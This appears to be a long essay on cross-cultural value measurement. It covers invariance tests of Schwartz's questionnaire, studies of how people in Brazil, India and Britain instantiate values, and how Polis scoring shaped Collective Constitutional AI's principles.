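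Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire never uses the word "values". Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). One portrait for universalism describes a man who "thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally". Women read the same description of a woman. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that this indirect method suits people who may not have put their values into words. Four of the six answers express some similarity and only two express none, because people tend to think it is good to find values important.

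A respondent is therefore in much the same position as someone taking a recognition test, and has the same reasons to say yes too easily. The answers also mainly show how much a value such as universalism matters to a person, not what that person looks for when deciding whether somebody has been treated equally.

### From a value to an answer

Nobody can observe directly how much a person values tradition. Researchers infer it from the answers with a simple model:

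answer = intercept + loading × value + error

"Value" is how strongly the person holds the value. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is at zero on the model's scale, so it is higher for portraits that are easy to agree with. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word. Researchers estimate the loadings from how strongly answers to different portraits correlate. If people who identify with one security portrait also tend to identify with the other, then under the model this is because both answers depend on the same underlying value.

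Researchers then check for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance means that the same portraits go together in every country and the values they measure remain distinct. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, which lets researchers compare how a value relates to something else, such as age or voting, across countries. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Researchers need scalar invariance to safely compare averages and say that one country values security more than another.

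Different intercepts can make two countries appear to differ on a value they hold equally. Suppose Country A and Country B both have an average level of 3 for tradition on the model's scale, and all the loadings are 0.8. Two portraits measure tradition, one of a man who is humble and modest and one of a man who follows the customs of his religion or family. In Country A, both portraits have an intercept of 1.5, so the average answer to each is 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9. In Country B, the translator chose a word for "customs" that makes people think of food and festivals, which nearly everyone likes. This raises the customs portrait's intercept to 2.5 and its average answer to 4.9. A researcher who averages the two portraits gets 3.9 for Country A and 4.4 for Country B, and wrongly concludes that Country B is more traditional.

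An invariance test can catch this mistake because Country B scores a full point higher on the customs portrait but the same on the modesty portrait, and no single difference in how much people value tradition could produce both results. But if the translation had raised both intercepts by a point, the answers would look exactly like those from a country where people valued tradition 1.25 units more, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The questionnaire would pass the test, and the researcher would report a difference that didn't exist.

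Politeness could have this effect too. If people in Country B are more willing to say that any portrait is like them, all the intercepts rise together. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average answer across the questionnaire from each of their answers, which leaves only how each value compares with the person's other values. The correction doesn't help when only the tradition portraits are easier to accept.

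### Twenty-five European countries

*A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) applied these tests to the second round of the European Social Survey. In 2004 and 2005, 47,537 people in 25 countries answered a short version of the questionnaire. It had 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

Davidov first analysed each country separately. No country's answers distinguished all ten values. The answers distinguished eight values in ten countries, including France and Poland, but only five values in five others, including Greece and Spain.

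To compare the countries, he used a seven-value model that had worked in the survey's first round. It merged universalism with benevolence, power with achievement, and conformity with tradition, because the answers to the portraits in each pair were too closely related to separate. Even this model failed in 11 of the 25 countries, where the answers distinguished fewer than seven values. Without a shared structure, the loadings couldn't be equal across all 25 countries either.

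The other 14 countries, including Germany, France, Poland and Sweden, did share the structure. Davidov tested for equal loadings by requiring them to be the same in every country and checking how much worse the model fitted the data. He used a common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1 and which researchers usually want to be at least 0.90. With equal loadings, the index fell from 0.914 to 0.903, which he accepted. When he also required equal intercepts, it fell to 0.794, far too low. Researchers could therefore use the data to study whether people who value security are also more wary of strangers in all 14 countries, but not whether Poles value security more than Swedes do.

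Merging values also limits what we can conclude from the successful comparisons. Language models often mislabelled universalism as benevolence in the Russian texts, and the short questionnaire can't distinguish the two either. Two countries could have the same score on the merged value even if people care more about strangers in one and more about their friends in the other. Davidov points out that the merged values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, so merging them doesn't contradict the theory. He expects a longer questionnaire to distinguish more of them.

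He was surprised to find that eight countries that had fitted the shared structure in the first round no longer did two years later. Yet when he compared the two rounds within each of 19 countries, both loadings and intercepts were equal, although he had to adjust the model for ten of the countries. People's understanding of the portraits probably hadn't changed much in two years. Some countries may have only just passed in the first round, so that small changes in the data made them fail in the second.

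### Longer questionnaires

Adding portraits helps. In *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, Cieciuch and Davidov (2012) gave 1,204 students in Poland and Germany a version with 40 portraits. They could compare averages for nine of the ten values using all 40 portraits, but for only seven using the 21 portraits closest to the short version.

Part of that improvement comes from the standard they used, partial invariance, which requires only two portraits with equal loadings and intercepts across countries to compare averages for a value. The 40-item version has six portraits for universalism, which form 15 possible pairs, so it is much easier to find two that meet the standard. Some portraits also failed to work as intended. In Poland, one about forgiveness was so weakly related to the rest of benevolence that Cieciuch and Davidov dropped it.

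Schwartz and his colleagues then wrote a version with 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 narrower values. They cut each portrait to one sentence and made it about what is important to the person. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) examined answers from about 3,000 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. An earlier analysis of the same answers had found equal intercepts for 10 of the 19 values.

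Ten is a generous count, because only stimulation and one form of self-direction had equal intercepts on every portrait in all eight countries. Three more values met the partial standard in all eight, and the other five failed it in at least one. For seven other values, including tradition, achievement and humility, the analysis found no countries with equal intercepts.

Cieciuch and colleagues thought the exact test might be too strict, so they tried one that allows small differences between countries instead of requiring them to be zero. They let the differences vary around zero with a variance of 0.01, which means about 95% of the differences between two countries' intercepts would be within 0.2 points on the six-point scale. Sixteen of the 19 values passed this test, and the other three passed when the researchers raised the variance to 0.02.

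One of those three was stimulation, which had passed the supposedly stricter test in every country. The two tests judge fit in different ways, so the approximate test isn't always easier to pass. Some portraits also differed by more than the allowance even though their value passed overall. For instance, the intercept for the portrait about being creative was out of range in Finland and Poland. Cieciuch and colleagues say that nobody knows how large the allowance should be, and that their participants were a convenience sample of students. If researchers can widen the allowance until a value passes, a pass mainly reflects how much difference they were willing to ignore.

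The short questionnaire did less well under the lenient test. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, applied the test to the answers of 274,447 people in 15 countries that took part in six rounds of the European Social Survey. They grouped the values into four broad families. Two families, openness to change and self-enhancement (power and achievement), passed in almost every round. Self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) and conservation (tradition, conformity and security) passed only in some of the countries.

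### Forty-nine groups and 32 language versions

Schwartz and Cieciuch later tested the final version of the 57-portrait questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. In three of the four families, the structure was the same and the loadings were close enough to equal across all 49 groups. The self-enhancement family failed the test of structure until Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed for two pairs of portraits with very similar wording. It then came close to passing the test for equal loadings. None of the four families had equal intercepts.

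The self-enhancement portraits fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arab Israelis. The fit tended to be better in countries that scored higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity have less reason to distinguish between success, wealth and power over others. If they are right, the poor fit reflects a real difference in how people think about values, and what counts as three values in Switzerland may be closer to one in Ghana.

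The samples make it hard to generalise about countries. Local researchers recruited whomever their own projects needed, so the average age was 19 in Costa Rica and 45 in Britain, and 81% of the Portuguese participants were women. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that this variety made the test harder to pass. That makes the equal loadings more impressive, but unequal intercepts could reflect differences between the samples, such as age, as well as differences between countries.

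Schwartz and Cieciuch accept that they can't compare averages, but say equal loadings still let them compare value hierarchies, the order in which each group ranks its values. This seems too generous, because the easier customs portrait that raised Country B's score for tradition in the earlier example could also have moved tradition above security in Country B's ranking. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that societal security came first in China, unlike in other cultures. Across the 49 groups, it had only the seventh-highest median. The Chinese may care more about a stable society, or the Chinese portraits for that value may be easier to accept, and equal loadings don't show which explanation is right.

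### Whether a failed test rules out comparison

Most psychologists who compare groups don't run these tests. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that researchers had tested for invariance in 4% of 929 comparisons. It also reports 174 new tests, of which only 26% reached the level needed to compare averages. If a failed test makes a comparison meaningless, many published comparisons in psychology are probably meaningless.

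The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks a value questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in every country. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he objected to treating "internal coherence", the way a measure's items go together, as the main test of its quality. He thought it more important that a measure is strongly linked to the things it should predict.

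Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, added a mathematical argument that many failures come from the limits of the answer scale rather than from how people understand the questions. Suppose everyone understands a portrait the same way, with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. In Country A, equal numbers of people hold the value at levels 0, 1 and 2, so they answer 3, 4 and 5. In Country B, the levels are 2, 3 and 4. People there would answer 5, 6 and 7, but the scale stops at 6, so they answer 5, 6 and 6. The straight line that best fits Country B's answers has a loading of 0.5 and an intercept of about 4.2. Both differ from Country A's, even though the portrait means the same to everyone.

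Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that other statistical models treat answers as ordered categories, so researchers can allow for the limits of the scale and still test for invariance. The example above is a problem for the straight-line model, which most of the studies of Schwartz's questionnaire used, but it doesn't show that invariance is unimportant.

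The two sides also disagree about how items relate to a value. In the model used so far, the value comes first and the answers reflect it, so answers about the same value should correlate. Welzel and colleagues think of a value more as a total that researchers build up from its parts. Savings and property both count towards a household's wealth, for example, even if people with large savings don't usually own houses. Items that form a total needn't correlate in the same way in every country. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating values like this. The choice also matters for whether two people hold the same value, because they could reach the same total with entirely different answers, just as two households can be equally wealthy with entirely different assets.

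Welzel's side would check a measure by seeing whether countries' scores correlate with, for example, their level of democracy. The critics' most persuasive objection is that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. If people in richer countries used the top of the scale less often, whatever the question, their scores for obedience would be lower. A researcher would then find the expected link between wealth and independence even if people everywhere valued obedience equally. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his co-authors stand by their argument that failed tests are an arithmetical by-product of large differences between group averages.

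The dispute continued in 2025, when Kusano and colleagues argued in *The mismeasure of culture* that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as admitting students. A test that favours one group does harm in those decisions. Researchers who compare cultures, they say, are looking for cultural differences and shouldn't remove them as bias. They also recommend checking whether countries' scores correlate with outside measures. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance shouldn't decide which studies may go ahead, but doubts that such correlations settle whether the scores are comparable. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) calls invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison.

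That middle position seems right, since a failed test doesn't show how wrong a comparison is. If two countries' intercepts probably differ by no more than 0.3 on a six-point scale, their ranking is safe when their scores differ by 2 points but not when they differ by 0.2. Researchers could report how large a difference between intercepts would reverse their conclusion, which would be more useful to readers than a pass or a fail.

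A study published in September 2026, *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, takes a similar approach. It assumes that each item works the same way everywhere, but calls this its most consequential assumption and admits that it isn't exactly true. It therefore advises readers to treat the countries' scores on social liberalism as a ranking and not to rely on the distances between them. But even a ranking can be wrong when countries are close together, as Country A and Country B were. The study also compared results from different survey programmes, since most of the countries appeared in more than one, and found that the results didn't agree.

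Researchers have also started to compare language models with survey respondents. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) does this with the latest European Social Survey data, which include the 21 portraits, and cites earlier studies that found equal loadings for the short questionnaire. Equal loadings among human groups don't justify comparing the groups' averages, and they are even weaker evidence about a model. A model may rate almost any admirable portrait as like itself, which would raise its intercepts whatever its priorities.

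### What people picture when they answer

Even if a questionnaire passed every test, people could still have different acts in mind when they answer it. Davidov calls equal loadings a necessary condition for people in different countries to understand the questions alike. Schwartz and Cieciuch go further and conclude that most of the values have "virtually the same meaning" in all 49 groups. But meeting a necessary condition doesn't prove that people understand the questions alike.

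One benevolence portrait describes a man who thinks it very important to help the people around him. Suppose people in Country A picture lending money to a cousin, and people in Country B picture sitting with a neighbour in hospital. The portrait's loadings and intercepts will still be equal if answers rise with concern for others by the same amount in both countries, and if the portrait is equally easy to accept in both. The two countries will then pass the test and get the same score, although their people may behave quite differently when a cousin asks for money. Researchers found such differences in what people take a value to cover when they asked people in Brazil, India and Britain for examples.

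Differences within a country are even easier to miss, because the test compares only whole countries. Suppose that in every country, half the people who read the customs portrait think of prayer and the other half think of recipes. The test would find no difference between countries. Yet a devout woman and an atheist who cooks his grandmother's recipes could both answer 5 and be counted as equally traditional.

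A country full of people like Ruth could also get the same honesty score as one full of people like Tom, with equal loadings and intercepts. Davidov recommends supplementing the statistics with in-depth interviews in which researchers ask respondents how they understood the questions. Even a few conversations in each country might reveal the prayers and the dumplings.

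## The same value word with different examples in Brazil, India and Britain

Researchers have to ask for examples to find out what people have in mind when they answer a values questionnaire. Hanel and colleagues collected examples from 630 people, mostly students, in João Pessoa in north-east Brazil, Dharwad in south-west India and Cardiff in Wales. They expected the examples to differ more between the three groups than ratings of how important values are usually differ between countries.

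The examples people think of also affect how they act on a value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a person's value can relate to a behaviour only if the person believes the behaviour is an example of that value. In *Value Instantiations*, Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues (2017) find a stronger link between values and behaviour when the behaviour is a typical example of the value. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, describes a British experiment in which people who had read about the environmental benefits of sharing cars then recycled more. They didn't use noticeably more scrap paper or switch their computers to energy-saving mode more often, and Hanel found that Britons rarely think of either as a way to protect the environment.

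### What comes to mind

Hanel and colleagues chose 23 values from Schwartz's list, mainly ones they expected to produce varied examples. Each participant received four values and described situations in which each one mattered, who was involved and what those people did. In each country, between 23 and 44 people answered about each value. The researchers counted the most frequent words, then reread the answers to see what people had meant.

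As examples of protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilian participants mentioned throwing rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. The Britons more often mentioned recycling, switching off lights and walking short distances, while the Brazilians more often mentioned saving water. For creativity, 57% of the Britons mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. Indian participants brought up caste when they wrote about equality, and some Brazilians associated family security with electric fences.

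These examples make the countries look more different than they were, because answers also varied widely within each country. At least half the participants mentioned the same example in only 12 of the 69 groups of answers (23 values in each of three countries), and none of those 12 was Indian. Rubbish bins and art were the only examples whose frequency differed by 50 percentage points or more between two countries. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people varied more within countries than between them. They note that earlier research found the same for how important people consider different values, with country explaining only 2–12% of the differences between individuals.

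People in the same city can differ considerably in the examples they give of honesty. In Cardiff, 21 of the 36 people who wrote about honesty mentioned relationships, one of the most widely shared examples in the study. Yet the chance that two people picked at random from the 36 had both mentioned relationships was only one in three.

The method probably missed some differences between countries. An example given by 45% of Brazilians and no Britons would fall short of the 50-point threshold. Answers also varied so much within each country that few examples were common enough anywhere to produce a gap that large.

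The answers were also hard to compare. Brazilians wrote nearly twice as much as the other groups, so they had more chances to mention any given example. Most Indian participants were writing in a second language, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers. The lack of widely shared Indian examples may therefore reflect the participants' English more than their values.

People may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Earlier research in Britain had found that people often think of women and Black people when they consider equality, but the Cardiff participants mentioned neither group. A list of examples shows what comes to mind first, and people may accept many others if somebody suggests them.

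### Recognising other people's examples

Hanel and colleagues' second study tested whether people would recognise examples they might not have thought of themselves. It involved 427 students in Brazil and 250 in Britain. The researchers left out India because of the problems with the earlier answers. They used 138 examples, six for each value, taking most from the first study and adding the rest themselves. Participants read an example, such as "Saving water", and chose which of six values it promoted most or answered "don't know".

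The researchers counted an example as correctly matched if participants chose its original value significantly more often than any other answer. Britons matched 110 of 137 examples and Brazilians 94 of 138, with 86 matched by both groups. Britons recognised saving water as a way to protect the environment, although they had seldom thought of it unprompted. Hanel and colleagues compare this to how few people name a penguin when asked for a bird, though nearly everyone knows that it is one.

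Examples from abroad weren't always harder to recognise. Britons matched about as many of the examples that had been typical only in Brazil (37 of 56) as Brazilians did (37 of 57). Brazilians matched fewer of the typical British examples than Britons did (34 of 46, compared with 45), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The groups disagreed sharply about five examples. For "Living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline, while 83% of Britons chose freedom. Most Brazilians thought customer service promoted social justice, and most Britons thought it promoted helpfulness. A Brazilian and a Briton who both value freedom might therefore both admire a friend who ignores what everyone else is doing, but the Brazilian might see self-discipline in him and the Briton freedom.

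The many correct matches are good evidence that both groups understood the value words in broadly the same way, but weaker evidence that people would apply the values alike. Someone who thinks recycling is a waste of time can still tell that "protecting the environment" is the expected answer. Clara could likewise match the story of her saying "fine" on a bad morning to honesty without agreeing with Ruth that it was a small lie. The participants sorted examples under values but didn't say whether failing to do these things would go against the value.

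### Equality in Turkey

Two groups can endorse a value equally and still disagree about whom it covers. Hanel compared Turkey with 30 other countries in the fourth round of the European Social Survey. Turkish respondents identified about as strongly as other Europeans with a person who thinks it is important that people are treated equally and have equal opportunities. The averages were 2.06 in Turkey and 2.10 elsewhere, on a scale from 1 (strongest endorsement) to 6 (weakest).

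Turkish respondents agreed more than the others that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. On a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), they averaged 2.20 and the others 3.61. They also agreed more that a woman should be prepared to cut down on paid work for the sake of her family, with an average of 2.14 compared with 2.86.

In Turkey, people who endorsed equality more strongly were slightly more likely to agree with the two statements about women and work (correlations of 0.11 and 0.13), so support for equality in general went with slightly less support for gender equality. In the other countries the correlations were −0.01 and −0.06, so endorsing equality barely predicted people's views on women and work there either.

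Hanel suggests that some people may apply equality among men and among women, but not between men and women. Others may think that equal treatment should reflect differences in what men and women need or owe to others. Either view would explain how someone could sincerely endorse equality and still give men priority for jobs.

The differences between the averages support this better than the correlations do. A correlation of 0.13 is tiny and could result from a habit of agreeing. People who say yes to most things will endorse equality and also agree that men should have more right to a job, even if they see no connection between the two. That habit is much less likely to explain the 1.4-point gap on the jobs question, because Turkish respondents endorsed equality only about as much as everyone else.

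People can also disagree about what "fairness" means. Suppose Walter and Denise, the Republican and the Democrat from the discussion of the moral graph, both want their employer to share out a bonus fairly. Denise wants everyone to get the same amount, and Walter wants the people who did more work to get more. A survey that asked only whether fairness mattered to them would count them as agreeing. In 2023, Atari and colleagues revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey of people's moral concerns, and divided fairness into equality and proportionality. On the revised survey, Denise could score higher on equality and Walter on proportionality.

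### Different circumstances or different values

People may give different examples of a value simply because they live in different places. When Hanel and colleagues wrote, Brazil's homicide rate was 25 times Britain's, so a Brazilian parent had much more reason than a British one to think about fences. Wales is rainy and north-east Brazil is dry, so a student who moved from Cardiff to João Pessoa might start saving water within a month without caring any more about the environment.

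On this view, the two groups are like Ruth and Clara, who disagreed over "fine" although they were looking for the same thing. The Brazilian and the Briton might both look for whatever most damages their local environment and find different things.

Circumstances can't fully explain the differences, though. Saving water is part of daily life in the region around Dharwad, yet the Indian participants hardly mentioned it. Hanel and colleagues suggest that they may have taken it for granted, or seen it as a necessity rather than something they do for the environment. Only the second possibility concerns what the value covers, and a list of examples can't show which is right. National circumstances also don't explain why students in the same city gave such different answers, although their families and neighbourhoods may have differed.

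A better test would give both groups the same cases to judge, with enough detail that people don't have to imagine the circumstances themselves. Suppose researchers describe a mother who could afford an electric fence but doesn't buy one, and ask whether she is neglecting her family's security. In one version, nobody has broken into a house on her street for ten years, and in the other, armed burglars come every month.

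If the difference between the countries comes from circumstances, Brazilians and Britons should give similar answers to each version. Perhaps 10% of each group would say the mother on the safe street is neglecting her family's security, and 70% would say so about the mother on the dangerous one. If the two groups differ in what they think family security requires, the gap should remain, with perhaps 70% of Brazilians and 20% of Britons criticising the mother on either street. Real results would probably be less clear-cut, but they would show how much of the original difference disappears when everyone judges the same street.

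The second study by Hanel and colleagues came close to this, since Brazilians and Britons received the same examples. But most of the examples were short phrases with no setting, so a Brazilian and a Briton who read "Saving water" could still imagine different situations.

The same method could help explain the Turkish answers. Some respondents may have given men priority because they assumed a man's wage usually supports a family. Researchers could describe two equally qualified applicants, a man whose wife has a good job and a woman who is her children's only support. Respondents who were thinking about family income should now favour the woman.

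A researcher could ask those who still favour the man whether choosing him treats the two applicants equally. If they say yes, they apply equality differently from someone who would object. If they say no but think the choice is right anyway, they agree with the objector about what equality requires but consider something else more important. Asking only who should get the job would not separate these two groups, just as asking only whether to praise the dull novel would make Ruth and Clara seem to disagree about honesty.

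Researchers should also compare individuals, because people in the same country gave such different examples. They could ask each participant to judge 20 cases and count how many verdicts each pair shared. If two Britons typically agreed on 14 cases and a Briton and a Brazilian on 13, nationality would be a poor guide to whether two people apply a value in the same way.

### The same answer from different priorities

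People who reach the same verdict on a case may still rank the values behind it differently. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, looked for such people in Re3Culture, a dataset with answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose realistic questions they thought touched on important values in their culture. For each question, they selected and ranked the values that mattered to their judgement, then wrote an answer. They did this once according to their own views and once according to what they believed their community expected.

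To compare two answers, Yao and colleagues had a language model reduce each one to its conclusion, without the reasons. They converted the conclusions into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They treated conclusions as similar if the score was above 0.8.

Comparing the rankings took more work. A participant's top value received a weight of 2 and each other chosen value a weight of 1, and the researchers scaled the weights to add up to 1. They then calculated the cheapest way to turn one person's weights into the other's. Moving weight between two values costs more when the embeddings of those values are further apart:

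distance = total of (weight moved × cost of the move), where cost = 1 − cosine similarity of the two values

Suppose two people both choose saving resources and respecting free choice, but rank them in opposite orders. One has weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other has 1/3 and 2/3, so a third of the weight has to move from one value to the other. If the two values have a similarity of 0.4, the distance is 1/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.2. Yao and colleagues looked for distances above 0.15, so this pair would qualify. If the similarity were 0.7, the distance would be 0.1 and the pair would not qualify, despite the opposite rankings.

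In one pair that did qualify, two people in Singapore considered whether neighbours should pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice, and the similarity between their conclusions was 0.969. The first person ranked educating people with facts above using resources wisely. The second put people's freedom to choose first, followed by keeping participation voluntary and adapting support to individual needs. The distance between their values was 0.276.

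Yao and colleagues present three such pairs as illustrations and don't say how many pairs in the dataset met both thresholds. One of the three is less convincing. Two participants were asked whether to accept exam notes from a classmate who expects a favour in return. One, in China, advised finding out what the classmate expected before deciding. The other advised against simply accepting the notes if one might be unable to return the favour. The similarity was 0.806, just above the threshold, but the first participant might well take the notes after a friendly conversation. Both were also describing what they thought their community expected, so their rankings may not have been their own.

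Another result in the same paper is better evidence that people's answers can fail to show their priorities. A language model judged whether participants' full answers, including their reasons, fitted the values they had ranked. About 95% of the answers were consistent with the chosen values, but only 35% clearly reflected the order in which participants had ranked them. When the researchers swapped the top two values, 84.5% of the answers still fitted.

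A questionnaire wouldn't have revealed these priorities either. Yao and colleagues used participants' answers to Schwartz's 21 portraits to predict which of two values each person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated the values people chose into Schwartz's ten, and its mistakes may have lowered the figure. Still, two people with identical questionnaire scores could easily rank their values differently when solving an actual problem.

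Changing a case could show whether a difference in ranking matters. The researchers could tell the two people in Singapore that the whole neighbourhood will lose power tonight unless nearly everyone sets their air conditioning to 25°C. The one who cares about using resources wisely might now accept some pressure from neighbours, while the one who put freedom first might still object. If the two still agreed in this case and several others like it, a developer could probably ignore the difference in their rankings.

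## Votes on short statements in Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can ask people which rules for a chatbot they approve of, without asking for their reasons or priorities. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, did this with about 1,000 Americans. Participants wrote and voted on short statements such as "The AI should be honest", and the statements with the broadest support became principles for training a model (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

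In Constitutional AI, Anthropic trains the model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution, so a different list can produce a different chatbot. Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed with one another and suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides".

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers required them to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this requirement had attracted more spam. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on 30 before adding one of their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to get them started.

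Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which doesn't match their totals. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't do so.

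The researchers then ranked the statements by a score that rewards agreement between groups. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the statements they kept was about 0.72, only slightly above the median of 0.70.

Three people merged similar statements by hand and settled their disagreements by consensus. They also turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution has 75 principles.

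Nobody voted on the wording of principles that merged several statements. For example, three separate statements became one principle, which favours the response that most encourages the common good, inspires peaceful dialogue and helps communities flourish. If 90% of people approved of each statement, as few as 70% might approve of all three.

### How Polis scores a statement

Participants voted on a modified version of Polis, an open-source web application for collecting and comparing opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone hasn't seen a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote of those who have. It then draws a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together,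 and divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them best. The participants in the Anthropic exercise fell into two groups.

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement. It multiplies the estimates to get the score:

score = (agree + 1)/(votes + 2) in Group A × (agree + 1)/(votes + 2) in Group B

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If a group casts only one vote on a statement, and it is a yes, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 100%. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so it lowers the estimate.

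Suppose 100 people in each group vote on a statement, and 90 in each agree. The score is 91/102 × 91/102, or about 0.80. If 98 agree in one group and only 40 in the other, the score is 99/102 × 41/102, or about 0.39. Some of that drop comes from lower total support, 138 people instead of 180. But if the same 138 were split evenly between the groups, the score would be 0.47. Multiplying therefore penalises a statement for dividing the groups, and a large group can't get a rule adopted if a small one rejects it.

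A statement could enter the constitution even if one group approved of it noticeably more than the other. It needed about 85% approval in each group if both liked it equally, but if 98% of one group approved, 75% of the other was enough.

How strict the cutoff is also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found three groups, a statement with 90% approval in every one would have scored 0.71 and missed the cutoff, even though its approval was just as high. Scores from two exercises are therefore hard to compare unless both have the same number of groups.

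### Groups that aren't parties

The two groups were based on how participants voted on the statements, not on political party. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy, so their results can't show whether Republicans agreed with Democrats.

Suppose 98% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats approve of a statement, but each opinion group contains equal numbers from both parties. Approval would be 69% in each group, and Polis would show no division. This may not have happened often, since two of the statements that divided the groups raised a familiar political disagreement about whether the AI should put the common good above individual rights or individual liberty above collective welfare. Groups based on votes also have an advantage over parties, because Polis groups people by how they disagree about the chatbot, whatever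 their politics.

Each person voted on only about 38 of the 275 statements, however, so Polis had to fill roughly 86% of the table with averages. If it had chosen the statements at random, two participants would have voted on only about five of the same ones. That is too few to tell whether Walter and Denise want the same chatbot, even if Polis puts them in the same group.

Small and colleagues designed Polis to make better use of a small number of votes by showing people more of the statements that help to place them on the map, rather than choosing statements at random. Polis also gives priority to new and popular statements. Other things being equal, a statement with 90% approval gets four times the priority of one with 45%, so an unpopular statement may collect too few votes for a reliable estimate.

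Even if the votes had been divided equally among the statements, each would have had only about 139, or 70 from each group if the groups were the same size. An approval rate of 85% within a group would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Many statements close to the cutoff could easily have fallen on the other side with different voters.

### Why vague statements do well

Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the exercise found agreement on "arbitrary comments" such as "The AI should always do the right thing". Hardly anyone could object to that statement, because voters can each apply their own idea of the right thing. They can agree with it whether they think the chatbot should talk the Christian girl out of an abortion or give her the address of a clinic.

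They aren't entirely fair to the exercise. That statement isn't among the 75 principles, and another of their examples, "The AI should not give advice", failed because too few participants agreed with it. But some of the actual principles are just as empty, such as those that call for the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile", or is "most acceptable".

The scoring makes this likely, because every added detail gives somebody a reason to disagree. Suppose 95 of 100 people in each of two groups approve of "The AI should be fair", which scores 0.89. Somebody then proposes a more useful version, that the AI should give both sides of a political dispute equal space. Of the 95 in each group, 10 in one now disagree because one side may have the facts wrong, and 20 in the other disagree because some views don't deserve the space. The score falls to 0.63, and the specific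 statement is left out of the constitution while the vague one gets in, even though 80% of voters approved of the specific one.

The scoring can also exclude statements that put one value ahead of another. The two statements about the common good and individual liberty did this, and neither had enough support across the groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

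Honesty causes a similar problem. One principle favours the response that is "most open and honest" and most willing to go along with a conversation "without filter", which Tom would like. Another favours the response least likely to give information without high confidence that it is valid, which is closer to the truth-seeking idea of honesty. If a user asks for a frank guess about whether a business will fail, the first principle encourages the chatbot to answer and the second encourages it to hold back. Both had broad support, perhaps from many of the same people, but the votes don't show which should take priority.

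Some fairly specific statements also scored well. Participants approved of a chatbot that asks for clarification when it doesn't understand a question, adapts to people with disabilities, and can't be tricked into breaking its rules by a user who pretends it is in training. Few people have a reason to oppose these. Details that people disagree about lower a statement's score, but developers often need guidance most on those details.

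### Whether approval is enough

Ruth and Tom could both vote for "The AI should be honest" without sharing a value, which is why Klingefjord and colleagues recommend values cards instead. But people can agree on a rule without sharing a value. Huang and colleagues wanted the model to behave as the public would prefer, which requires only that the public approve of its behaviour. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks AI should follow principles that are widely held to be fair, and that no one has to find the true moral theory first. He adds that people may accept the principles a fair process produces even if they disagree with them.

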